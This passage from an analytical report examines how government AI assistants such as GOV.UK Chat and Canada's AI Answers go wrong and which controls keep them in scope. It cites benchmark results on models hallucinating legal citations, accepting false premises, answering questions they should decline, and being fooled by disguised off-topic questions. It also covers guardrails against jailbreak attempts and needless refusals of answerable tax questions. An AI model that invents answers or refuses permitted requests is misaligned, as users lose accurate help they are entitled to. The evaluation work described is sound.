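Nearly every assistant described so far had official sources, and several had instructions to keep to them. An answer can still go wrong at five points between the government's pages and the user's screen, as the following invented question illustrates.

Suppose a government pays a Winter Grant to people over 75 with less than £10,000 in savings. Care home residents can claim only if they pay all their own fees, and claims close on 31 January. In December a man types: "My mother is 79 and moved into a care home in June. She has £9,000 saved. Now that the deadline has moved to March, can she still get the Winter Grant?" A careful official would reply that the deadline is still 31 January, and that his mother meets the age and savings rules but can claim only if she pays all her own fees.

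### The page is missing, out of date or contradicted

Official sources can be outdated or incomplete. Suppose the department raised the savings limit from £8,000 to £10,000 this year and updated the main page but forgot to update a leaflet. Both documents are official, and the search may return either. An answer that accurately followed the leaflet would wrongly rule the mother out. If the care home rule appears only in a staff manual, a search of public pages can't find it.

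Einarsson and colleagues report that reviewers flagged an outdated source in only 16 of the 262 replies they examined, even though Evrópuvefur's archive of 742 expert answers is ageing. The figure is probably low because the assistant often declined to answer questions about recent events.

Even a current document can contain an old rule. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools for American lawyers, all of which used retrieval. One tool, Lexis+ AI, stated a rule about when police may search a car and, as support, cited a real case that had overturned the rule. The court had to describe the old rule to abolish it, so the software could find it in the text. Government pages that announce a change often describe the old rule too.

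The makers of these tools had promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and one advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Two of the tools hallucinated on more than one question in six, and the third on one in three. The test covered products from spring 2024, so these figures should not be read as today's error rates. How the tools failed is still instructive, because later systems use the same approach.

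### The search finds the rule but not its exception

Even if every page is correct, the search can miss the exception. The son's question mentions the Winter Grant, savings and a deadline, so the most similar passages will probably come from the main eligibility page. The exception may be on a page about care homes that uses the terms "residential accommodation" and "local authority funding". If the search returns five passages and the exception is in the sixth, the model receives a clear, official account that is incomplete, with no sign that a sixth passage exists.

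Similarity to a question is a poor guide to whether a rule applies. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned a real court order by a different judge, probably because the order used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was named William Luther.

In the first GOV.UK Chat pilot, the software handled each page as a single unit, and Government Digital Service found that some questions went unanswered because the page was too long. Cutting pages into passages solves that problem but can separate a rule from its exception. For example, one passage may end with "You can claim if you have less than £10,000" and the next may begin with "This does not apply if you live in a care home".

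Official pages are full of such conditions because they are written for everyone. When Majithia and colleagues built their benchmark of questions about British services, they chose not to grade answers directly against whole GOV.UK pages. The grading model would have had to work out which of a page's conditions applied to the person asking, and they thought that would introduce too many errors. An assistant has to work this out for every user.

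### The model fills the gap

If the exception is missing, the model has only a general rule, a question about a care home and whatever it learned in training. It may have learned that some other benefit stops after four weeks in a care home and apply that rule to the grant. Or it may ignore the care home and answer from the general rule. The MyCity answer about tips similarly went beyond its source.

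A model can apply a general rule even when the retrieved passage states an exception. Magesh and colleagues suggest that it may be following its training, which may have included far more text about the rule than about the exception.

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, measured how often a model fills a gap when it should decline. Foo and Khoo work at Singapore's GovTech. Their test, PolicyBench, has 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. It works as follows:

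1. A language model breaks official documents into single facts and writes one question and answer for each.
2. Software discards questions that resemble one another, so that no remaining fact should answer another fact's question.
3. For each question, the researchers remove the fact that answers it and leave the rest of the collection in place.
4. The model under test, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, receives the question with material from what is left. It ought to decline.

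The researchers varied the instructions and the material they gave the model. The basic prompt told it to cite its sources and indicate when it found nothing relevant. The strict prompt told it to rely only on the supplied material and to decline if the answer was not there.

| Material supplied | Declined, basic prompt | Declined, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | Not tested |
| The whole remaining collection | 26.6% | 49.2% |
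| The five most similar entries | 40.2% | 60.7% |

In the best case, the model still answered 39 of every 100 questions it should have declined. Graders found 33% of those answers at least partly correct, so about 26 of the 39 were mostly wrong. A second model with web search was not a reliable safeguard because it rated 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual.

PolicyBench covers only one model, which is now two years old. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. Its source was a fan-written encyclopedia of the game as it stood on 31 March 2025. 700 of the questions could be answered from that version, and the other 300 were unanswerable because they concerned features the encyclopedia covered only later. Without any documents, the models responded that they lacked the answer to 17% of the unanswerable questions on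 average. With five retrieved passages, they did so for 56%.

Letting the models request up to two more rounds of passages made this worse. Admissions fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model had correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. In the benefits example, a wider search might likewise turn up another grant's care home rule.

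A game is very different from social security, and a service with a narrower task can do better. Evrópuvefur's assistant ran mainly on one of Google's larger Gemini models. Among its archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% said that the material was insufficient. That is encouraging, but about one in eight of these failures still came without a warning.

### The question contains a mistake

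The deadline for the Winter Grant has not moved, though the son may have read about a proposal to move it. The model can correct him if the search returns the page with the deadline. Otherwise, it may accept what he wrote and tell him that his mother has until March.

Einarsson and colleagues found this sort of error in their web-search answers. One question was based on the false premise that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution, and reviewers judged that the answer failed to address the question properly. In a preliminary trial, Magesh and colleagues asked a legal tool a question that misstated Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. In the main test, however, the tools did better on the 22 questions with false premises than on the other kinds. The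 grading helped their results, because a reply that no relevant source existed counted as correct only on these questions.

An assistant can also reject a true premise. One DeclineCraft question was about copper horse armour, which the game's makers added after the cut-off. The model Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such denials separately from honest admissions of ignorance, because the older pages could not show that the item did not exist. MyCity made the same kind of mistake when it told shopkeepers that no rule required them to accept cash.

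If the department really had moved the deadline yesterday, and the assistant's stored pages were a week old, a model that "corrected" the son would be misleading him. The safest reply gives the deadline listed on the page, the page's date, and a place to check for changes.

Blocking answers when the model's confidence is low may not catch these cases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, on a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model's confidence in its answer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from questions the model should not have attempted. A model can be confident about March because March follows naturally from the question.

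### A general rule becomes advice

Even after the assistant has found every relevant rule and corrected the deadline, it doesn't know who pays the care home fees. It should ask, or explain that the mother's eligibility depends on who pays. Answering "Yes, your mother can still claim" would assume a fact that nobody has supplied.

Models often answer even when they lack the information they need. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models did well on questions they could solve but declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information. A model could recognise in its reasoning that something was missing and still give a definite answer. In such cases the model fails to act on what it has noticed, so a model that is only better at noticing gaps might not help the son much.

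The style of official guidance makes it easy for an assistant to slip from stating a rule to judging someone's case. Government pages commonly address the reader directly, with sentences such as "You can claim if you are over 75." On a web page, the reader decides whether the sentence applies. When an assistant gives the same sentence in reply to "My mother is 79", it reads as a verdict on her case, even if the assistant has copied it word for word.

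### How small errors add up

Each step may look reliable by itself, but a good answer depends on all of them. Suppose that searching, reading the passages and writing the answer each succeed 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three succeed on about 86% of questions (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857). About one question in seven goes wrong somewhere, compared with one in twenty for any single step. Making one step perfect would raise the overall success rate only to about 90%. With five steps at 95% each, the rate would be about 77%.

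In practice, failures at different steps are seldom independent, since an awkwardly worded question may cause both the search and the model to fail. The overall success rate would be 95% if all three steps failed on the same questions and 85% if each failed on different ones, so simply multiplying the three rates gives a result close to the worst case. A failed step also doesn't always produce a false answer, because the model may decline to answer when it lacks the relevant passage.

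*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined which steps fail in practice by giving ten models a web search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question came from a single official page and had eight options. One or more were correct, and a model had to choose all of the correct options and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77%, while five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93%.

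To sort the errors by cause, the researchers then gave the model the correct page and asked again without search. If the answer was still wrong, they attributed the error to comprehension. If it was now right, they checked the record of the first attempt to see whether the model had searched and, if so, whether it had found the page. On average, 34.5% of errors came from not searching and 37.6% from searching without finding the right page. In most of the rest, the model had found the page and still answered wrongly.

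An official assistant can avoid the first kind of error by searching every time, as GOV.UK Chat does for questions about guidance, but this may not help much on its own. In Liu et al.'s tests, giving models the results of one automatic search raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with no search. Models that could run several searches of their own gained ten points. The DeclineCraft result appears to conflict with this, but the two tests measure different things. Extra searching helps when the answer exists somewhere but can do harm when it doesn't, and an assistant cannot determine in advance whether it exists.

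Average accuracy was also higher on federal questions (66%) than on local ones (57%). Someone asking about a council's hardship fund may therefore get worse answers than someone asking about a national pension.

### Why a system prompt is not a hard limit

A common response to these failures is to write firmer instructions. The software puts the system prompt, which contains these instructions, before the retrieved passages and the user's question, and the model processes all of it as one text. The model produces its reply piece by piece, and every part of that text can affect the next piece. Because developers train models to give the operator's instructions extra weight, an instruction such as "Use only the guidance supplied" makes unsupported sentences less likely, but not impossible.

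A hard limit works outside the model. If the operator removes a page from the store, the search cannot return it. If the software never passes a question to the model, the model cannot answer it, however it is worded.

PolicyBench gives some idea of how much effect an instruction has. With the same five entries, the strict prompt raised the share of questions declined from 40% to 61%. That is a large increase for a few sentences, but still a poor result because the rule was supposed to have no exceptions.

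Instructions about sources can have even less effect. Evrópuvefur's web-search prompt included a list of trusted sites and asked the model to prefer them. When Einarsson and colleagues ran their 287 questions with and without the list, adding it raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The prompt allowed other sites, which may be perfectly good sources, but an official who read it could wrongly assume that most citations would come from the list.

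OffTopicEval, the test of single-purpose assistants by Lei and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on limits to subject matter. It used system prompts for 21 roles, such as a bank helper, that stated what each could and could not do and gave examples of proper refusals. Each role received 50 suitable questions in English and 3,351 unrelated ones. The unrelated questions came in a plain form and in a disguised form, which a model had rewritten to look like the role's normal business. The table shows six of the models.

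| Model | Accepted suitable questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

All six had the same written rules, so the differences come from the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the disguised questions than the plain ones, which no operator would have guessed from the prompt.

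The position of an instruction matters too. When the researchers added a reminder of the system prompt after the user's question, Llama-3.3 refused 98% of the plain off-topic questions and still accepted 98% of the suitable ones. But the same reminder cut another model's acceptance of suitable questions from 74% to 37%. Earlier turns in a conversation also affect what a model refuses. In a test of one role, Llama-3.3 refused nearly every plain off-topic question at first, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one.

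### Where does "political" begin?

Even a model that followed every instruction would need to know what the instruction covers. Suppose the Winter Grant's assistant must not answer political questions, and people ask:

- Who can claim the grant?
- When did the government cut it?
- How many people lost it after the cut?
- Did the minister break a promise by cutting it?
- Which party would restore it?

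Most officials would answer the first and decline the last. They would probably disagree about where to stop in between, and the same official might decide differently on another day. The word "political" can describe a subject, a motive or a tone, and the model was trained on text that uses it in all three ways. Near the middle of the list, a model may answer one time and refuse the next, which may partly explain America.gov's inconsistent replies. A separate off-topic filter would have to classify the same middle cases.

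OffTopicEval leaves such cases out. Three people checked whether each suitable question belonged to its role, and the researchers kept only the questions all three agreed on. The middle cases would be hard to score because a test needs a right answer and the officials have not agreed on one.

Even a rule that confines the assistant to matters of record leaves hard cases. For example, someone will soon ask for official figures that compare two governments, and the office will have to decide whether the assistant should provide them.

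### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models reduce some of these errors. Models' scores in CIVI ranged from 45% to 78% on the same questions with the same search tool. Misunderstanding the right page when it is present accounts for only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro is at most about one question in a hundred. The benchmark probably understates this problem, since it excludes questions that require two pages, and the Winter Grant question requires at least two. Leading models also resist off-topic questions much better than small ones, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025.

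Progress in admitting ignorance is less clear. In DeclineCraft, larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted ignorance. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about things that do not exist, cites earlier findings that models across a range of sizes fail to decline, and that training them to reason can make this worse. The effect of reasoning varies, though. In OffTopicEval, reasoning before replying lowered one Qwen-3 model's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 97% to 38%, but raised another's from 82% to more than 99%.

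Most of the models in DeclineCraft were open-weight, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. I would not assume they do without testing them, because a developer can make a model more knowledgeable without making it more willing to decline questions.

Other causes are outside the model. A chatbot can't work out who pays the mother's fees if her son hasn't mentioned it, though a good one will ask. A good one might also point out that the leaflet and the web page give different savings limits and that the page is newer, but it can't tell which limit the department's staff are applying this winter. If the care home rule exists only in the staff manual, the best reply is that the published guidance doesn't cover care homes, and someone in the department still has to write a page that does.

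## Which technical controls kept answers within scope?

Britain and Canada have published enough about their assistants, GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers, for outsiders to judge the controls. Each assistant covers a whole national government, and each team tested its assistant on thousands of members of the public. The accuracy figures are high, but they are for complete systems in which many things changed at once. Evidence on single controls comes mostly from laboratory tests, many on older models.

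### How GOV.UK Chat narrows what the model can say

The Government Digital Service built its first prototype in July 2023 and relied mainly on a prompt to keep the model to official pages. The Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the next pilot, in late 2024, was also restricted to business questions, and that the team had added guardrails to help determine which questions the assistant should answer. The current version covers guidance on every subject, so it relies more on the other controls.

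The strictest control limits which pages the assistant can search before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and DSIT recorded in October 2025 that a filter let about 100,000 of them into the assistant's store. The search cannot return the rest, whatever the user types. The filter removes documents likely to contain personal data and content the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot. LITRG noted in July 2026 that the assistant does not use the staff manuals of HMRC, the British tax office. Those manuals cover many difficult cases that the public guidance omits, so the assistant will sometimes have no answer for such cases.

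GOV.UK's publishing system sends each new or updated page to the store, so the assistant shouldn't have to work from last month's copy.

Government Digital Service explained in its account of the engineering that the team splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings attached to each passage, so that a rule stays with its context. A passage that begins "This does not apply if you live in a care home" would reach the model with the name of the benefit above it. The team also reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight, which the search uses alongside similarity of meaning. A current guide can then outrank an old announcement whose wording is closer to the question.

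The question router is a language model that picks one response strategy from a fixed set, which gives it more options than a filter that can only accept or refuse. The assistant can point someone who asks for advice to a useful page, or ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. The team added clarifying questions after the web pilot, in which some people asked about matters within scope but in words the assistant could not answer with confidence.

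To write an answer, the model receives each passage in a fixed format, with the page's description and headings, and must reply in a fixed format that cites the passages it used. The team credits this with preventing invented links. A partial answer also points to the nearest relevant guidance.

The developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes the checks before and after this step. Before the model answers, one check tests whether the user is trying to defeat the safeguards and returns a pass or a fail. Afterwards, another compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any the draft breaks. The rules cover subjects such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and "political rhetoric". Each check also calls a language model, so it can misjudge a sentence just as the model that wrote it can. The detailed rules are in a private repository, so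 outsiders can't see what counts as political rhetoric, the question that caused so much trouble for America.gov.

The team has also ruled out quick fixes to individual answers, because a service that covers all of GOV.UK needs fixes that work on every topic. New York seems to have patched individual answers in MyCity instead.

### What happens to 1,000 questions

People tried to defeat GOV.UK Chat's guardrails 508 times during its two pilots, and the team reported that none of the attempts succeeded. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in a later four-week test in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

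Suppose people ask 1,000 in-scope questions, both rates apply to the same pool, and the accuracy rate counts only questions that received an answer.

| Outcome | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answered accurately | 1,000 × 0.88 × 0.90 | 792 |
| Answered, but not fully accurately | 880 − 792 | 88 |
| Not answered | 1,000 − 880 | 120 |

About four people in five get a fully accurate answer. False refusals and other missing answers outnumber faulty ones, and some of the 120 people will phone instead. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the government thinks the assistant could handle up to half the enquiries at some government call centres.

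Some of the 88 are incomplete rather than false. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published content, and the team explains that an "inaccurate" answer has often dealt with some parts of the question and missed others. Ruby Flanagan, who tested the assistant for Which? after its launch, got an incomplete answer about tax on rental income. It gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering, but did not explain that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, or mention new digital reporting rules for landlords. When Flanagan asked about those rules directly, the assistant gave the thresholds and dates, so the guidance was already in its store.

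Other errors are worse than omissions. The wrong answer LITRG got about a house given to a sister, for example, could leave someone with a large, unexpected tax bill. The published figures do not separate the two kinds of error, so a reader who sees "90%" cannot tell how many of the remaining answers are dangerous.

Accuracy and answer rate are also hard to interpret separately. If the team made the final check stricter and it stopped half of the 88 faulty answers along with 5% of the good ones, the assistant would give 752 accurate answers and 44 faulty ones. Its accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, but its answer rate would fall from 88% to 80%. This would be an improvement only if sparing 44 people a faulty answer is worth turning away 40 who would have had a good one. A press release that mentioned only accuracy would leave out those 40 people.

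The rise from 76% to 90% cut faulty answers by more than half, but the controls were not the only cause. During the project, the team moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Anthropic's Claude, while also changing the search, the prompts and the checks. The team attributes the improvement to both its data scientists and advances in the models.

Users do not seem to have become much more satisfied. In 2023, just under 65% of 157 survey respondents were satisfied, compared with 64% in the app test. The latter figure apparently comes from 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and satisfaction could have improved without the survey showing it. People may also have come to expect more from chatbots by then. They also disliked waiting, since satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers.

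The final check makes the wait feel longer. Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, but GOV.UK Chat has to finish the draft and check it before showing any of it to the user. The team is considering showing the first part of the answer early, which would mean redesigning some of the guardrails.

### GOV.UK Chat since its wider release

The assistant became available to all app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no figures. If all those questions had been in scope, the pilot's rates would imply about 1,300 faulty answers and 1,800 missing ones.

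Later official accounts add little about accuracy. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from August, covers screens and wording. In March a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had told the House of Lords in a written answer that "independent evaluation" was part of the assessment, but she gave no results (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). LITRG thought accuracy on its own tax questions was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was small and covered only one subject.

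In her test, Flanagan asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. Her first two attempts drew replies that the assistant could not give advice or could not answer. On her third, she got a message explaining that the response had not met the content guidelines and might be unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. She then asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and the assistant still would not answer. The first two replies appear to have come from the router. The message on the third attempt suggests that the router let the question through, the model wrote a draft, and the final check withheld it.

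The refusals are defensible, because "how do I reduce my tax?" asks for a recommendation. But GOV.UK has pages on which gifts are exempt from inheritance tax, and a partial answer could have described them without recommending anything. The final check is supposed to catch advice, but it passed the flat "No" to LITRG's question about repaying the winter fuel payment. The check may respond more to how a question is worded than to what the answer commits the government to. Two examples can't establish this, but a test could compare questions worded as requests for advice with plainly worded questions that call for a judgement.

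There is also a gap in what the check looks for. DSIT's description of it mentions advice, language, tone and quality, but not groundedness, which is whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The answer about the sister's house, for example, would not break a rule about tone. The team measures groundedness when it evaluates new versions of the assistant, but that is different from comparing every live answer with its passages before the user sees it.

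### How AI Answers keeps to federal pages

Canada's AI Answers, which the Canada.ca Experience Office began testing in the summer of 2025, searches government websites when someone asks a question and downloads the pages it needs, instead of keeping a large store of copied pages. This guards against outdated copies, but the assistant still depends on the search finding the right page. The trials used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the team wrote additional prompts for ten institutions, including the tax agency, the immigration department and Health Canada.

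The federal budget of 4 November 2025 tested this arrangement. The team added a prompt for the finance department within the hour, tried out questions and adjusted the page addresses as soon as the budget pages appeared. The team reported that every budget question from the public received a clear and accurate answer. That result depended on both live downloads and people working through the announcement, and a change to an obscure benefit would be unlikely to get the same attention.

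Gil Côté, the product manager, demonstrated the assistant in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). When he asked about the minimum age for a driving licence, a provincial matter, the assistant referred him to his provincial or territorial government. When he asked if Santa Claus was real, it replied that it had found no answer on Government of Canada websites. When he wrote only that he had trouble signing in to his account, it asked for more details. In each case the user learns why there is no immediate answer. MyCity's apologies, by contrast, wrongly implied that the city's own services were off-topic.

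When Côté included a name and a phone number, the software never sent the question to the model. Ryan Hyma, a technical adviser, described several layers of checks, some using simple pattern-matching and others using language models. He said the checks on the finished answer cover accuracy and bias as well as harm. That would go further than the published account of GOV.UK Chat's final check, but the presentation included no figures for how many errors these checks catch.

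The most unusual control is the limit of three questions per conversation in Canada's AI Answers. *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (Canada.ca Experience Office, 2026) reports that the team capped the length of both conversations and questions because research and adversarial testing showed that long ones made the model drift and rely more on its training data. GOV.UK Chat also uses earlier messages as context, but *About GOV.UK Chat* only advises people to clear their chats before changing the subject, which it says makes answers more accurate.

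A cap on questions is more dependable than tips, since few users read tips, but it most restricts people with complicated circumstances. Someone who has lost a job, moved province and started caring for a parent may need more than three questions. In Côté's demonstration, replying to the assistant's request for details seemed to count as one of the three.

The third trial found that follow-up questions were "2% more likely to contain errors". If that means two percentage points, the error rate would rise from roughly 3% to 5%, which would be a good reason for a cap, but a relative increase of 2% would be too small to matter. The trial measured only follow-ups within the cap, so it cannot show how much worse a tenth question would be.

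Answering in French required a separate control. In early tests, French answers were less accurate than English ones, and the model often invented French web addresses by translating the English ones. The team changed the process so that the model receives French search results and an English translation of the question, writes its answer in English and then translates it into French. By the second trial, French scores were almost the same as English ones and much better than when the model worked entirely in French. This comes close to testing a single control, though the team published no figures for the earlier method. GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the British government cannot yet guarantee its accuracy.

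In the second trial, 12% of questions were about the assistant itself, so the team wrote a page about AI Answers and let the assistant read it. This is a modest fix for a real danger, since the MyCity chatbot had contradicted its own page's warning about professional advice.

### Why accuracy rose while approval fell

The Canada.ca Experience Office ran three trials, each on a wider set of pages than the one before.

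| Trial | Questions | Pages with an invitation | Accuracy | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 2 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 12 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 112 | 96.7% | 65% |

The one-point rise between the first two trials could easily be chance. It is also unclear how many answers experts graded in the first trial. One passage of the office's report gives 800, while another gives 13% of answers, or about 230. In the third trial, an AI system scored 174 of the 1,155 graded answers. This makes little difference to the result, because even if the system had passed all 174, the accuracy rate among the answers experts graded would still be about 96%.

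The definition of "accurate" matters more. In the second trial, the experts found errors in 5% of answers but rated only 80.5% as "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. About 14% of answers therefore counted as accurate despite falling short in some way. The British assessors might well have failed many of these, since they require an answer to meet every standard of published content. Canada's 95% is therefore not evidence that AI Answers performs better than GOV.UK Chat, which scored 90%. The Canadian results also don't include an answer rate, so nobody can work out how many of 1,000 questions would be answered accurately, answered wrongly or left unanswered.

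Positive feedback fell by 23 points over the same period. The office wrote that satisfaction "remained strong" as the trials moved to more complex topics. The change of topic probably explains much of the fall. The first trial invited people from sign-in pages, while the third covered employment insurance, public service pensions and Indian status. Someone who learns they must wait longer for a payment may press "No" even if the answer is accurate.

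The officials who graded the answers most often criticized them for linking to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed. AI Answers gives a single link and tries to keep its answers to four sentences, so a poor link leaves the user with little else. An accuracy score would barely reflect this problem, even though someone looking for a form would notice it immediately.

The feedback comes only from users who chose to give it, and the office did not report how many did. Still, a drop that large warrants a closer look, even when accuracy is rising. According to the Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca*, the service is expected to launch in the 2026–27 financial year.

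### Off-topic classifiers

GOV.UK Chat uses a large general model to sort questions. The guardrail that Chua and colleagues built in Singapore in 2024 is a small model that only detects off-topic questions, which makes it cheaper and faster to run. A classifier learns from examples, but a service that has not launched has no record of the irrelevant things people will ask it, so they developed a method that doesn't need that record.

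1. The developers describe the kinds of assistant they have in mind and the kinds of question each might receive.
2. A large language model writes many system prompts from this description, with relevant and irrelevant questions for each.
3. The developers train a small classifier on these pairs.

The classifier reads the system prompt as well as the question, so a tax office and a library can use the same one without retraining. Chua and colleagues found that it beat simpler methods, and they released the models and the data.

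The invented questions are also its main weakness, because a language model tends to write tidier questions than real users do. An operator would need to test a classifier on real messages, including ones with misspellings and incomplete sentences, before trusting its rate of false refusals.

The operator should also try two harder kinds of question from later work. Lei and colleagues used disguised questions in OffTopicEval, and Chandradevan and colleagues used questions that belong to the subject but can't be answered from the documents.

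Even a perfect off-topic classifier would have prevented few of the known serious failures. Questions about tips, housing vouchers and the winter fuel payment were all within the scope of the services that received them, and the answers caused the harm. A topic filter mostly prevents embarrassments for a government, such as a tax assistant writing poetry. This is useful as long as the filter does not also turn taxpayers away.

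### Scripted and curated answers

Some governments, including Los Angeles, avoided the problem by not letting a model write answers. This older approach controls all four sides of scope, because an official can check the subject, source, kind of help and tone of every answer before users see it.

Scripted answers can still be incomplete or answer the wrong question, but users can spot a mismatch more easily than a false statement. The parent who asked Ask Jamie about Covid and got advice on condoms could see that the answer was no use. An employer who gets a fluent but wrong paragraph about tips can't tell that it is wrong by reading it.

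Having officials write and approve each answer by hand limits how much a chatbot can cover. GOV.UK Chat's store holds about 100,000 pages. Writing one answer per page, at an hour each, would take one person about sixty years, and officials would have to check the answers again whenever the rules changed. Approval by hand suits a narrow service, such as the Alaska court's guide to probate, much better than one that covers a whole government.

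AI Answers partly combines the two approaches. It gives the model expert-validated answers as examples, alongside the official pages. The model still writes the reply, so it may reword an approved sentence in a way that changes its meaning. A safer system would show approved text word for word for a few hundred questions where a mistake could lead someone to lose a home, wages or a visa, and let the model answer the rest. It would still have to recognise those questions reliably, but matching is more manageable with a smaller set.

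### Comparing the controls

The table separates measured effects from those known only from a builder's description. The measured effects come from different tests, so we cannot tell from them which control is strongest.

| Control | What it limits | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted collection of pages | Sources | Measured: Evrópuvefur's archive answers addressed 48.5% of questions, and its open-web answers 91.5%, but reviewers flagged a source in 35% of the web answers | No answer where the collection has a gap |
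| Search before answering | Sources | Measured: in PolicyBench, five retrieved entries raised correct refusals from 1.8% to 40.2% | Some delay, and errors when the search misses an exception |
| Re-ranking by type of document | Sources | Builder's account, without a separate figure | May push down an older page that still applies |
| Live page downloads | Old copies of sources | Builder's account of budget day in Canada | Some delay, and dependence on the search |
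| Strict instructions | Subjects, sources and kind of help | Measured: in PolicyBench, a strict prompt raised correct refusals from 40.2% to 60.7% | Can cause false refusals: one reminder halved a model's acceptance of suitable questions in OffTopicEval |
| Question router | Subjects and kind of help | No separate figure | An extra model call, and refusals such as those on inheritance tax |
| Off-topic classifier | Subjects | Measured by its makers, largely on invented questions | False refusals, which increase as the threshold tightens |
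| Check on the finished answer | Kind of help and official voice | No separate figure | A longer wait, and some good answers withheld |
| Cap on conversation length | Drift away from sources | Builder's tests, without figures | Three questions per conversation |
| Scripted answers | All four sides of scope | Charlie answered two of six questions accurately, too few for a reliable rate | Narrow coverage and a great deal of staff time |

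The controls with the best evidence are giving a model relevant official material and telling it plainly to stay within that material. Even with both in place, models in PolicyBench still answered many unanswerable questions. It therefore makes sense to add a router and a final check to catch these failures, but nobody has published a figure for how many either one catches in a live government service.

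The Canadian and UK governments have both compared their assistants with consumer chatbots. Côté reported that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of questions people often ask on Canada.ca, while AI Answers scores above 90%. The Government Digital Service reported that its assistant beats widely used consumer tools on questions about government, but did not give those tools' scores. General models do make serious mistakes on these subjects. The Open Data Institute reported that, in tests for the CitizenQuery benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

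Such comparisons support choosing a purpose-built service over an off-the-shelf one. They can't show which part of the service led to the better results, since the two products differ in their sources, instructions, search and checks. Côté did not say which version of ChatGPT the team had tested or whether it could search the web, and a model with web access might have done much better.

To measure what one control contributes, a team could run the same questions through the system with the control on and then off, and have people grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. It could do this privately with past users' questions, so nobody would receive an unchecked answer. GOV.UK Chat's team is well placed to start, because it keeps questions, answers and the details of individual model responses for 12 months. If those details include the drafts that the final check withheld,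 experts could grade them as they grade published answers. The check justifies the delay it adds if most of those drafts are faulty. If most are sound, it is turning away people like Flanagan for little benefit, and the team could loosen the rule that causes most of the mistakes.

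## Can a person rely on what a government assistant said?

Suppose a beekeeper asks his national government's assistant whether he needs a permit to export honey, and the answer is no. He spends $2,000 on a shipment. Border officials turn it back, and the agency behind the assistant fines him $1,000 for exporting without a permit. He wants the fine cancelled and his $2,000 back. In most countries, different rules govern the two claims.

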